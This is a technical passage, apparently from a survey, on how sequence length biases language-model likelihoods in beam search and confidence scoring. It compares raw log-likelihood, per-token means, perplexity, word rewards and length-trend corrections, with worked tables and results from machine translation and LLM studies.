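| 10 | 24.9 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 23.8 | 0.86 |
| 150 | 22.5 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 0.31 |

At a beam size of 1,000, 37.3% of the translations were empty. When Murray and Chiang added a tuned reward for each word, BLEU at that beam size rose to 25.7, which is strong evidence that length bias caused most of the loss in translation quality.

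They trace the problem to label bias, a known weakness of models that build an output piece by piece. They illustrate it with a program that translates the French *un hélicoptère* one word at a time. *Un* alone doesn't determine whether the English article should be "a" or "an". Suppose the program gives "a" a probability of 0.7 and "an" 0.3. After "a", it divides the probability among "helicopter" (0.40), "chopper" (0.35) and "whirlybird" (0.25). After "an", only "autogyro" is possible, so it gets a probability of 1. The best translation beginning with "a" then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.28, which is lower than the 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 for "an autogyro".

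The program gave "an" too much probability when it lacked information, and it cannot lower that probability later. The probabilities after each word must add up to 1, so the total for outputs beginning with "an" stays at 0.3 whatever comes next. Murray and Chiang argue that the end token is the extreme case, since only the empty continuation can follow it. If the model makes the end token slightly too probable at the first step, no later factor can correct the mistake.

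Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, object to the term "label bias". Strictly, label bias arises when a program has to choose before it has seen the whole input, whereas an ordinary neural translation system reads the full source sentence before it writes the first word. Murray and Chiang (2018) had already noted this difference, adding that a model can still assign a wrong probability when it has the full input. The objection to the terminology is sound, but it doesn't affect the comparison of −10.1 with −10.2.

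### Exact search

Beam search can miss the most probable translation (the mode), so it could not show how often the mode was empty. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, answered this with a search guaranteed to find the mode. Listing every translation is impossible, but adding a token can only lower the probability, so the search can discard a partial translation and all its continuations as soon as its score drops below that of the best finished translation.

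The experiment used the 2,169 sentences of WMT15 English–German, a standard test set of news text. In the table, a search error is a sentence for which the method missed the mode.

| Search method | BLEU | Relative length | Search errors | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| beam size 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

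The model's most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences, and for almost all source sentences longer than 40 tokens. The ordinary system translated well because its search failed to find the most probable translation. A wider beam reduces these search errors, which makes the system more likely to output an empty translation.

Forbidding the empty translation didn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required a translation to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the most probable translations were still less than half as long as the source. They also searched for the most probable translation with the same length as the human one. This slower search finished on roughly half of the test set, where its translations scored 37.9 BLEU, against 37.0 for ordinary beam search. Raw probability was thus a good guide only when comparing translations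 of the right length.

### The mode or the model

Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the model was at fault. Eikema and Aziz reply that a strange mode is evidence against searching for modes, but only weak evidence about the whole distribution. They sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence from the full softmax. The sampled translations were about as long as human ones, while beam search in most cases gave shorter ones. Empty translations were rare. Depending on the language pair and the test set, the samples included at least one empty translation for between 2.8% and 33.3% of sentences, and those sentences averaged 1.2 empty translations per 1,000 samples.

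The model also spread its probability over so many translations that, for 46.7% of the English–German news sentences, no two of the 1,000 samples were the same. Eikema and Aziz consider the mode of such a distribution essentially arbitrary. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, found the same pattern of lengths in other language pairs. From Azerbaijani to English, for example, human translations averaged 15.5 tokens, samples 15.2 and uncorrected beam search 13.6.

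Both camps' measurements can be right. An output with a log-probability of −10.1 should turn up about once in 24,000 samples, so a test with 1,000 samples will usually miss it, and it barely affects the average length. But the output can still be a model error. Shi and colleagues removed every pair with an empty side from their English–German training data, and their German–English model still gave the empty translation a log-probability of −9.41, well above the −17.67 of the least probable first token.

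They attribute this partly to the shared end token. The model learns to use the same token after five words and after fifty, so it also assigns some probability to ending at lengths that never occur in the training data. When they gave translations of each length their own end token, the log-probability of stopping at once fell to −30.7, and the share of empty translations at a beam size of 512 fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. The remaining translations were still only 74% as long as the human ones, so the shared token explains the empty outputs better than it explains the general shortness.

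Label smoothing, a training technique that deliberately makes a model less certain, adds to the bias towards short responses. In Shi and colleagues' example, a model trained without it gives a 20-word translation an average log-probability of −0.40 per word. The total is −8.0, which is higher than the empty translation's −8.94. With label smoothing, the same translation averages −0.51 per word and totals −10.2, which is lower than the empty translation's −9.41.

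Even a model without such errors can have a bad mode. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine training data in which a small fraction of the outputs are junk, drawn from ten useless strings. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, the mode of a perfectly trained model is a good translation as long as less than a third of the data is junk. If a scientific paper has $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, that limit falls to about $8 \times 10^{-30}$, so even one junk example in a trillion makes junk the mode.

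The mode can also be better than a typical sample. In a collection of 100-word stories where each word has a one in ten chance of a spelling mistake, a sampled story has ten mistakes on average, but the mode has none. High probability can therefore indicate quality when good outputs are few and errors are varied, but it can also go with junk if the junk is repetitive and good outputs are varied.

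Eikema and Aziz's defence of the distribution doesn't make raw likelihood a better confidence signal. A program that ranks candidate answers by raw likelihood picks the most probable member of a small set, so it favours short strings in the same way. Even a perfectly fitted model would give low probabilities to good long answers, because it would have to divide the total probability among so many of them.

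The distortion should therefore be smaller for tasks with few acceptable outputs. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) found that it was in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*. They used the same type of network for translation and for grammatical error correction, where most of the sentence has to stay the same. Translation quality peaked at a beam size of 4 and then dropped sharply. Correction quality levelled off at a beam size of about 10 and didn't fall, even though beam search always found the mode from that size upwards. The most probable correction had an average probability of about 40%.

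### Large language models

Yoshida and colleagues extended the exact search to language models with seven billion parameters, using 1,000 written instructions as prompts. The mode was empty for 70.7% of the prompts with LLaMA, which was trained only to continue text. It was empty for 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions. Among the non-empty modes, Alpaca's was a placeholder for a missing output on 46 prompts, and LLaMA's often repeated the prompt. When the search could not return an empty response, 17.2% of LLaMA's modes were a fragment of typesetting code, according to *Making the Most of your Model* (2024).

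Prompts that called for longer answers had empty modes more often, even though the probability of an empty response stayed level or fell. Probability was divided among so many more good answers that the probability of each one fell faster. Most of the prompts that gave LLaMA a non-empty mode asked for a fact with a single answer. This suggests that length distorts raw likelihood least on short factual questions.

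Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the most probable output of a given length, using a Chinese–English translation model. For a headline about a bombing at a Thai tourist site that killed four people, the results were:

| Required length in tokens | Log-likelihood | What the most probable translation mentions |
|---|---|---|
| none | −7.91 | nothing (empty) |
| 4 | −9.22 | the deaths |
| 6 | −9.77 | the deaths |
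| 8 | −10.37 | the deaths and the country |
| 10 | −10.63 | the deaths, the country and the bomb |
| 12 | −9.60 | the deaths, the country, the bomb and the tourist area |

The 12-token translation has the most detail, and it is 2.8 times as probable as the 10-token one. But it is less probable than an empty translation, and less probable than the 4-token "Four people died", which leaves out the bomb, the country and the tourists.

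These models date from 2023 or earlier and are small by the standards of late 2026. Since further training cut the share of empty modes from 70.7% to 7.7%, the share in current chat models may be lower still. More recent experiments test whether seeking more probable responses helps, though they don't compute exact modes. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) tested eight decoding methods on open-weight Qwen and Olmo models, using six benchmarks. Setting a method to search harder almost always produced more probable responses, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose.

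Such searches can also fail for reasons other than length. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) reports beam searches that rank candidates by perplexity, which averages over the tokens and so removes the automatic penalty on long responses. Widening the beam from 1 to 4 still lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for a Llama model and 3.9 points for a Mistral model, and made no difference for a Qwen model. The paper attributes the drops to an unreliable score, because a search over more candidates is more likely to select one that the score overrates. When a separate model trained to grade reasoning provided the score instead, the same widening raised accuracy for all three models, by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

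Zenn and Geiping found that, across different questions from the same benchmark, responses with higher log-likelihoods tended to be correct more often, most clearly on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. One possible reason is that harder problems need longer solutions and also produce more errors, in which case raw likelihood would predict correctness partly because it reflects length. Among repeated responses to the same prompt, where difficulty is constant, they found no consistent relationship between probability and correctness.

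## Dividing by length: mean log-probability, geometric mean and perplexity

Since every token lowers a response's log-likelihood, the simplest correction is to divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens. This gives the mean log-probability:

$$\bar{\ell}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{L} \log p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in the response, including the end token. An extra token no longer lowers the score automatically. It does so only if its log-probability is below the average of the others.

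### One quantity on three scales

Raising $e$ to the power of the mean log-probability gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the $L$-th root of the sequence probability:

$$\text{GM} = e^{\bar{\ell}} = \Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{L} p_t\Bigr)^{1/L}.$$

Here $p_t$ is short for the probability of token $t$ given everything before it. If all $L$ tokens had this one probability, the response would be exactly as probable as it is now. Perplexity is the reciprocal:

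$$\text{PPL} = e^{-\bar{\ell}} = \frac{1}{\text{GM}}.$$

A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step.

The three measures rank responses identically once perplexity is reversed, since low perplexity indicates high confidence. They therefore have the same AUROC and PRR. Their calibration errors differ, and only the geometric mean always lies between 0 and 1.

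For answers A, B and C, the results are:

| Answer | Tokens | Log-likelihood | Mean log-probability | Geometric mean | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −0.62 | −0.31 | 0.73 | 1.36 |
| B | 20 | −1.03 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| C | 20 | −2.49 | −0.12 | 0.88 | 1.13 |

Dividing by length changes the ranking from A, B, C to B, C, A. B should rank above A if the score is meant to reflect how certain the model was of each token, because every token in B is more probable than either token in A. But C now also ranks above A, even though the model gave the name that answers C's question a probability of only 0.10. Dividing by length doesn't settle whether a confidence signal should rank C so high.

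Sources name these scores inconsistently. CVS Health's *Length-Normalized Sequence Probability*, a documentation page for an open-source package that scores model outputs, calls the geometric mean "length-normalized token probability". *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) uses "perplexity" for the average negative log-probability, without the exponential, so answer A would have a perplexity of 0.31 instead of 1.36. Both definitions of perplexity rank responses in the same order, but they need different thresholds. A rule that accepts responses with a perplexity below 1.2 requires a geometric mean above 0.83 under the usual definition, but only above 0.30 under the paper's.

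### The arithmetic mean is a different score

The ordinary average of the token probabilities, the arithmetic mean, looks like a close relative:

$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} p_t.$$

It isn't a fourth scale for the same quantity, because it can put responses in a different order. Here are two invented responses of two tokens each:

| Response | Token probabilities | Sequence probability | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
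|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| E | 0.99 and 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

D has the higher geometric mean and E the higher arithmetic mean. Both responses have two tokens, so length does not explain the difference. For responses of equal length, the geometric mean always gives the same ranking as the raw sequence probability, but the arithmetic mean may not.

The geometric mean is more sensitive than the arithmetic mean to very low probabilities. If one token in a twenty-token response drops from 0.10 to 0.01, the arithmetic mean falls by only 0.0045, while the geometric mean falls by 11%. Answer C has one token at 0.10, but its arithmetic mean is 0.946, close to B's 0.950.

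The arithmetic mean of the token probabilities is higher than the geometric mean unless all the probabilities are equal, so it is the worse choice when scores are already too high. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability is Not Enough*, computed both means over the reasoning and the answer together, for eight open-weight models on four sets of mathematics problems. The calibration error averaged 39.3 percentage points for the geometric mean and 42.4 for the arithmetic mean, which did worse in all 32 combinations of model and problem set. Errors this large make both means unusable as estimates of the chance that an answer is right.

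### The argument from entropy

The standard justification for dividing by length comes from Malinin and Gales. Because entropy adds up over the steps, a response of a hundred tokens can have ten times the total entropy of a ten-token one even if the model was no less certain at any point. Malinin and Gales therefore compare entropy per token, which information theorists call a rate. From $S$ sampled responses, they estimate it as

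$$\hat{H} = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{1}{L_s} \ln p(y_s \mid x),$$

where $L_s$ is the length of response $y_s$. With a single response, this is just its mean NLL per token.

The approximation $\log p(y \mid x) \approx -L\bar{H}$ also supports normalising by length, since dividing both sides by $L$ leaves $-\bar{H}$. The argument is strongest for long texts sampled from the model, where the mean NLL is close to the average entropy. An answer of two or three tokens gives a poor estimate of a per-token rate, because one improbable token can change the average substantially.

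It also matters whether the rate itself changes with length. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), the paper that introduced semantic entropy, interprets length normalisation as an assertion that the expected uncertainty of a response doesn't depend on its length, and adds that this is only sometimes approximately true. It fails whenever longer responses contain a larger share of easy tokens. The two wordings of the answer about *Emma* are an example, if each word is one token:

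| Response | Tokens | Sequence probability | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jane Austen" | 3 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| "The author is Jane Austen" | 6 | 0.41 | 0.86 |

Both responses make the same claim, and the model is about equally likely to write either. The longer one still gets a much higher normalised score, because its log-probability is divided by twice as many tokens. A threshold of 0.8 would accept the sentence and reject the bare name.

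The geometric mean, which CVS Health describes as "length-invariant", stays the same when tokens are added only if their own geometric mean equals the current score. People usually lengthen an answer by adding an introduction or repeating part of the question, and a model can predict most of that text easily, which tends to raise the score. Normalisation can therefore replace a bias towards short responses with a bias towards long ones.

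### The normalised score is not a probability

The raw probabilities of all complete responses add up to 1, but the geometric means of their token probabilities don't. For example, suppose a model has only two tokens, "a" and the end token, and gives each a probability of 0.5 at every step.

| Response | Tokens, with the end token | Sequence probability | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
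| a | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| aa | 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| aaa | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.5 |

A response with $n$ tokens has a probability of $0.5^n$, and the $n$-th root of that is always 0.5. The table goes on forever, so the totals are

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} 0.5^n = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} 0.5 = \infty.$$

A limit on length makes the total of the geometric means finite but doesn't bring it down to 1. *Lost in Contrast* (2026), a paper on how models answer questions about images, explains why the raw probabilities still add up to 1 under such a limit. At every step, the model divides all the probability of the text so far among its possible continuations, so the total doesn't change. If the limit is 100 tokens, the two-token model has 101 possible responses. Their raw probabilities add up to 1 and their geometric means to 50.5.

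Adding normalised scores therefore makes little sense. The two wordings about Jane Austen have a combined probability of 0.80, which is the chance that the model writes one or the other. Their geometric means add up to 1.59, which can't be a probability because it is greater than 1. Even so, one version of semantic entropy, described by Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024) in *MARS*, sums the length-normalised scores of all sampled answers with the same meaning. In such a sum, a group of long answers can outweigh a group of short ones that the model is just as likely to give.

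Bakman and colleagues acknowledge that the normalised scores are not a probability distribution, and they give a formula that would turn them into one by dividing each score by the sum of all the scores. The formula fails for the two-token model because that sum is infinite. It works for a finite list of answers, but the result then depends on which answers are listed. With only the two Austen wordings, "Jane Austen" gets 0.73 / 1.59, or 0.46. Adding a third answer with a score of 0.80 lowers this to 0.31, although the model and prompt are unchanged.

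In some settings it is better not to normalise. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that trains small models on sums of two single-digit numbers and scores every answer from 2 to 36. The first version used the mean log-probability per token, to offset the difference in length between one-digit and two-digit answers. The second version adds up the log-probabilities and finishes each answer with an end marker, so that the score for "2" no longer includes the probability of responses that continue to "20". Marques and colleagues explain that the per-token mean "is not the probability of any event", whereas the new score is the probability of one complete answer. They keep the per-token mean only as a separate measure of surprise, because it has the same unit as the training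 loss.

Their solution suits arithmetic because each number has one accepted spelling and the answers are almost the same length. It wouldn't work for comparing a name with a paragraph.

### What counts as length

Everyone who divides by $L$ has to decide what to count, and the choices change the score. One is whether to include the end token. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* multiplies four probabilities for the sentence "she went home", one of them for the end token, but gives the sentence a length of three. Applied to "Jane Austen", with token probabilities of 0.50, 0.97 and 0.80, the possible conventions give three different scores:

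| End token in the product | End token in the length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.73 |
| no | no | 0.70 |
| yes | no | 0.62 |

The choice of convention hardly matters for long responses. Dividing by 199 instead of 200 lowers a score of 0.95 by about 0.0002. But in a test that mixes one-word answers with whole sentences, the choice can change how the answers rank. The convention in the first row is the most consistent, because it takes the root of the complete response's probability and counts every factor in it.

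The average also depends on which tokens are scored. Many programs use a fixed output format that surrounds the answer with braces, quotation marks and field names. These tokens are almost perfectly predictable, so they raise the average. Adding ten formatting tokens, each with probability 0.999, to answer A would raise its geometric mean from 0.73 to 0.95. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) avoids this by averaging over only the answer's tokens, with each token's probability still conditional on everything before it.

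Software that enforces an output format removes the tokens that the format forbids and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which can make a doubtful token look certain. To avoid this, the same paper's method runs the network again over the finished text and takes the probabilities from the unrestricted softmax.

Tokens are an awkward unit because their boundaries depend on the tokeniser. Suppose two models both give "Anyhow" a probability of 0.25 as the next piece of text. If the first model's vocabulary contains the whole word, its geometric mean is 0.25. If the second model's tokeniser splits it in two, the geometric mean is the square root of 0.25, or 0.50, so the second model looks twice as confident even though the predictions are identical.

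This can happen within a single model too, because tokenisers split rare words into more pieces than common ones. Suppose a model is equally unsure of two surnames. "Smith" is one token with probability 0.30. "Szymborska" is four tokens, the first with probability 0.30 and the others with 0.99 each, because the start of the name makes the rest almost certain.

| Name | Probability of the name | Per token | Per character |
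|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Szymborska | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

For "Szymborska", which has four tokens and ten letters, the last two columns give the fourth root and the tenth root of the probability. Counting characters instead of tokens narrows the gap, but the rarer name still scores higher. The raw probabilities, which are almost equal, describe the model's uncertainty about the name better than either average.

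Characters have the advantage that they belong to the text and not to the tokeniser, and some scoring programs for multiple-choice tests use them for that reason. Bytes, the units in which computers store text, have the same advantage. The conversion between tokens and bytes is simple. If a text has $\eta$ bytes per token, then, as *zip2zip* (2025) sets out,

$$\text{PPL}_{\text{byte}} = \text{PPL}_{\text{token}}^{1/\eta}.$$

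At four bytes per token, a perplexity of 8 per token is 1.68 per byte. Because $\eta$ varies between responses, changing the unit can change their ranking.

Per-byte scores depend partly on the tokeniser, although many researchers describe them as independent of it. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show this in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* by scoring untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, such a model has a perplexity of exactly $V$ per token, so the smallest vocabulary scores best. Dividing by bytes removes that effect, but the score still varies with vocabulary size. The best size was about 24,000 tokens for English web text, 504 for Hindi and about 117,000 for Russian.

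The reason is that designers build vocabularies from common strings. A program that picks whole English words at random will produce a given English sentence more often than one that picks single letters at random. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that when two tokenisers give their untrained models different predictions in this way, no measure can have all three desirable properties: only the true distribution gets the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and untrained models tie. Per-byte scores have the first two properties.

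For a confidence signal, the second property matters most. The lack of the third does little harm when an engineer ranks responses from one model, because they all use the same vocabulary. It can cause problems when someone takes a threshold that worked for one model and applies it to another.

Multilingual text causes problems for all three units. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) reports a test of 50 small models, one for each combination of ten languages and five vocabulary sizes, trained on translations of the same texts. Under perplexity per token, the models with small vocabularies ranked highest whatever the language, because they split the text into more tokens. Under per-character and per-byte scores, Chinese came last because it needs fewer characters and bytes to convey the same content. Khmer, by contrast, looks better per byte because its characters typically take three bytes each,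 against one for a Latin letter.

The total NLL of each sentence, not divided by length, worked best. It did not correlate significantly with the number of tokens, characters or bytes. But this worked because the sentences were translations of one another, so each model had the same content to predict. Answers to different questions differ in content, as do a short and a detailed answer to the same question.

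### Partial corrections from machine translation

Developers of translation systems faced the choice between raw and normalised scores earlier, and several of them settled on something in between. One method is to divide the log-likelihood by a power of the length:

$$s_\alpha(y) = \frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{L^{\alpha}}.$$

The score is the raw log-likelihood when $\alpha = 0$, since the divisor is then 1, and the mean log-probability when $\alpha = 1$. Values in between partially correct for length. For example, a 20-token response is ten times as long as a two-token one, but at $\alpha = 0.5$ its divisor is only about 3.2 times as large.

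*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes how Google's engineers moved through these options. They first divided by the length, then found that an exponent of 0.6 to 0.7 usually worked better, and finally chose a formula with an added constant:

$$s(y) = \log p(y \mid x) \Big/ \left(\frac{5 + L}{6}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The constant weakens the correction for short outputs. Going from two tokens to twenty multiplies $L$ by 10 but $5 + L$ by only 3.6. So even at $\alpha = 1$, Google's formula doesn't give the same ranking as the mean log-probability, though the two are close when all the outputs are long.

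The third method adds a fixed reward $\gamma$ for each token, usually called a word reward:

$$s_\gamma(y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \gamma L = \sum_{t=1}^{L} (\log p_t + \gamma).$$

The second form shows that a token raises the score if its probability is above $e^{-\gamma}$ and lowers it otherwise. At $\gamma = 0.7$, this threshold is 0.50. With no reward, the threshold is 1, so every token lowers the score. Unlike the exponent, the reward has no setting that reproduces the mean log-probability. As $\gamma$ grows, the ranking depends increasingly on length, until the longest response ranks first.

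Here are the three answers under each method:

| Correction | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.62 | −1.03 | −2.49 | A, B, C |
| $L^{\alpha}$, $\alpha = 0.5$ | −0.44 | −0.23 | −0.56 | B, A, C |
| $L^{\alpha}$, $\alpha = 1$ | −0.31 | −0.05 | −0.12 | B, C, A |
| Google, $\alpha = 0.2$ | −0.60 | −0.77 | −1.87 | A, B, C |
| Google, $\alpha = 1$ | −0.53 | −0.25 | −0.60 | B, A, C |
| reward, $\gamma = 0.05$ | −0.52 | −0.03 | −1.49 | B, A, C |
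| reward, $\gamma = 0.7$ | 0.78 | 12.97 | 11.51 | B, C, A |

B ranks above C in every row because they have the same length, so no length correction can change their order. A's rank depends on the parameter. With a plain power of the length, A falls to second place at an exponent of about 0.22 and to third at about 0.61.

The theory doesn't determine these parameters, so developers tune them on sentences that have reference translations. Google's engineers tried a grid of values and kept those with the highest BLEU. For English to French, BLEU was 30.3 without any correction and rose to 31.2 at $\alpha = 0.8$. When they also penalised translations that left out parts of the source sentence, BLEU reached 31.4 with $\alpha$ anywhere from 0 to 0.4 and fell back to 30.3 at $\alpha = 1$. The length correction had partly been compensating for missing content, so once the second penalty handled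 that, a strong length correction lowered BLEU. They used $\alpha = 0.2$ in most of their experiments.

Other systems needed very different values of $\alpha$. *Machine Translation between Vietnamese and English* (2018) reports tests of Google's formula and of a simpler divisor, $(1 + L)^{\alpha}$, and recommends an $\alpha$ of 2 to 3. With $\alpha$ this high, the divisor grows much faster than the length, so it favours long outputs even when their average token is less probable.

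Murray and Chiang replaced the grid search for the word reward with a rule that learns it from about 900 to 1,000 sentences. The program translates them with the current reward and compares the lengths with those of the human translations:

$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma + \eta\,(L_{\text{human}} - L_{\text{output}}),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If the outputs are too short, the reward rises, and if they are too long, it falls. At a beam size of 10, the learned reward was 0.35 for English to French and 1.20 for French to English, so a token needed a probability above 0.70 to raise the score in one direction and only above 0.30 in the other. The reward also changed with the beam size, and Murray and Chiang recommend tuning it for every model.

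The tuned reward did not clearly beat plain division by length, which needs no tuning. For Russian to English, again at a beam size of 10, BLEU was 24.9 without correction, 26.5 with the reward and 26.2 with division. For German to English, the scores were 29.6, 30.3 and 30.7, in the same order.

Some tools still use exponents of this kind. LangChain's *length penalty*, a documentation page for a popular toolkit for building language-model applications, describes a setting that divides a candidate's log-likelihood by its length raised to a chosen power. Despite the name, a positive exponent favours longer outputs, because log-likelihoods are negative and a larger divisor brings them closer to zero.

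An exponent tuned for translation may not suit a confidence signal. Google's engineers and Murray and Chiang were choosing among translations of the same sentence, and they tuned their parameters to give translations with high BLEU scores or the right length. A confidence signal has to compare answers to different questions and separate the right ones from the wrong ones. The same formulas can be used for this, but an engineer would have to tune $\alpha$ or $\gamma$ again on answers already marked as right or wrong.

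## What an equal-weight average still gets wrong, and the repairs

The mean log-probability gives every token in a response the same weight. A response can get a high score even if the model was very unsure of the one word that matters, because many easy tokens outweigh that word in the average. The mean also tends to rise with length, since later tokens are easier to predict than earlier ones. Researchers correct for length by subtracting the part of the score that length predicts, and they reduce the influence of easy tokens by giving some tokens more weight than others.

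### Dilution

In answer C, the model gave the name that answers the question a probability of 0.10 and the other nineteen tokens 0.99 each, for a geometric mean of 0.88. Here is the same doubtful name in answers of different lengths, with every other token still at 0.99:

| Tokens in the answer | Sequence probability | Geometric mean | Lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
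| 5 | 0.096 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.083 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.037 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

The name has the same probability in every row, but the geometric mean climbs towards 0.99. In the 100-token answer, raising the name's probability from 0.10 to 0.90 would raise the geometric mean only from 0.97 to 0.99.

Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, give a real example from French–English translation in which the model was almost certain of most tokens and very unsure of a few. They study cascades, in which a small model passes doubtful questions to a larger one. If the score misses those few tokens, the small model's bad translation stands and the question isn't passed on. They point out that the raw log-likelihood can miss them too. Answer C has a log-likelihood of −2.49, while a 60-token response with every token at probability 0.95 has −3.08, so raw likelihood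 ranks C higher even though the longer response has no doubtful tokens.

Equal weights also cause the opposite error when the model is unsure of a token that doesn't matter. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, give the example of a model that is asked what an object's mass divided by its volume is called and answers "density of an object". Only "density" answers the question, but the model may be least sure of "of", because it could have continued in many other ways. When they tested OPT-13B, an older open model, on conversational questions, most tokens could be removed with little change in meaning, and together these tokens contributed most of the total NLL. This is partly because there are so many of them, since Duan and colleagues summed the NLL in each group of tokens rather than averaging it.

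### Later tokens are easier to predict

Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, measured how predictability changes during a response. They had a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 write 100 answers to each of 1,500 reasoning problems. From about the twentieth token onwards, the average log-probability rose by roughly 0.15 for every ten tokens. It also rose within sentences, by 0.08 for every five tokens. The exception was the first few tokens, which were also easy to predict because so many answers open with a stock phrase such as "To solve this problem".

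The rise can't continue at that rate for long, because a log-probability can't go above zero, and starting from −0.6 it would reach zero in 40 tokens. Only long answers have tokens at late positions, so some of the rise may also reflect differences between long and short answers.

Even a modest rise in token log-probability over the course of a response makes the mean depend on length. Suppose the first 20 tokens of every response have a log-probability of −0.5 each and all later tokens have −0.2. The geometric mean is then 0.61 for a 20-token response, 0.70 for a 40-token response and 0.77 for a 100-token response, although the model is equally sure at each position in all three. Gupta and colleagues call this over-correction. Using raw likelihood sends too many long answers to the larger model, while using the mean log-probability sends too many short ones. The same problem can arise when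 a program compares fixed answer options of different lengths.

Shi and colleagues correct for position inside the score by multiplying each token's probability by a factor that shrinks along the response and along the sentence:

$$p'_t = p_t \cdot e^{-0.001\,t} \cdot e^{-0.005\,d_t},$$

where $t$ is the token's position and $d_t$ its distance from the end of the previous sentence. In logarithms, this subtracts 0.001 per position, while the measured rise after the twentieth token was about 0.015 per position, so the formula removes only a small part of the trend. The gains were small too. With ten answers per question, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from 67.9% to 68.6%, and the accuracy of the answer that a judge model selected rose from 61.0% to 62.4%. Shi and colleagues built the formula to help a program search for varied answers, and these figures measure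 that search. They don't show how well the corrected score separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Subtracting the length trend

In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) keep the score's formula unchanged and remove the length trend afterwards. They first measured the trend in several uncertainty scores, using the base versions of three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and EuroLLM 9B. The tasks were translation into English (four language pairs each from the WMT14 and WMT19 test sets), one-sentence summaries of BBC articles (XSum) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They tested EuroLLM only on translation. They took 2,000 random items from each dataset.

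They fitted a straight line to each score as a function of length, with both on normalised scales. A slope of 0.45 means the line rises by 0.45 between the shortest and the longest response, so longer responses look less certain. A negative slope means longer responses look more certain. The results for Llama include mean token entropy, the entropy of the next-token distribution averaged over all steps. The first four rows are from WMT14.

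| Task | NLL | Mean NLL per token | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech–English | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| German–English | 0.45 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| French–English | 0.52 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Russian–English | 0.33 | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Summaries | 0.14 | −0.26 | −0.28 |
| Mathematics | 0.42 | −0.11 | −0.10 |

In translation, dividing by length removed most of the dependence on length and left a weaker one in the opposite direction. In the summaries, it reversed the dependence and strengthened it, changing the slope from 0.14 to −0.26.

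A length trend in the score is a fault only if quality doesn't follow the same trend. On the mathematics problems, quality partly did, since accuracy fell with length, with a slope of −0.28 for Llama and −0.19 for Gemma. Summary quality rose slightly with length, with a slope of 0.06 for Llama and 0.13 for Gemma.

Vashurin and colleagues conclude that translation quality is largely independent of length, but their detailed results only partly support this. They graded the translations with three trained models, COMET, XCOMET and MetricX, which gives 72 slopes of quality against length across all languages and systems. None of the slopes is steeper than 0.18 in either direction, but 47 are statistically significant at the 5% level.

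The repair starts with a line fitted to a training set of responses, which predicts the uncertainty score $u$ from the length $L$:

$$\hat{u} = aL + b.$$

The corrected score is the residual, the difference between the actual score and the predicted one:

$$u_{\text{new}} = u - \hat{u}.$$

This needs no labels. A response counts as uncertain if its score is high for a response of its length. Where quality really depends on length, a second line predicts quality from length, $\hat{q} = cL + d$, and the correction becomes

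$$u_{\text{new}} = u - \hat{u} - \hat{q}.$$

The second term is subtracted because uncertainty should be lower where quality is higher.

For example, suppose that the first line, fitted to the mean NLL of many summaries, is $\hat{u} = 0.30 - 0.001L$, and that the second is $\hat{q} = 0.70 + 0.001L$. Two new summaries then come out as follows:

| | Short summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 20 | 180 |
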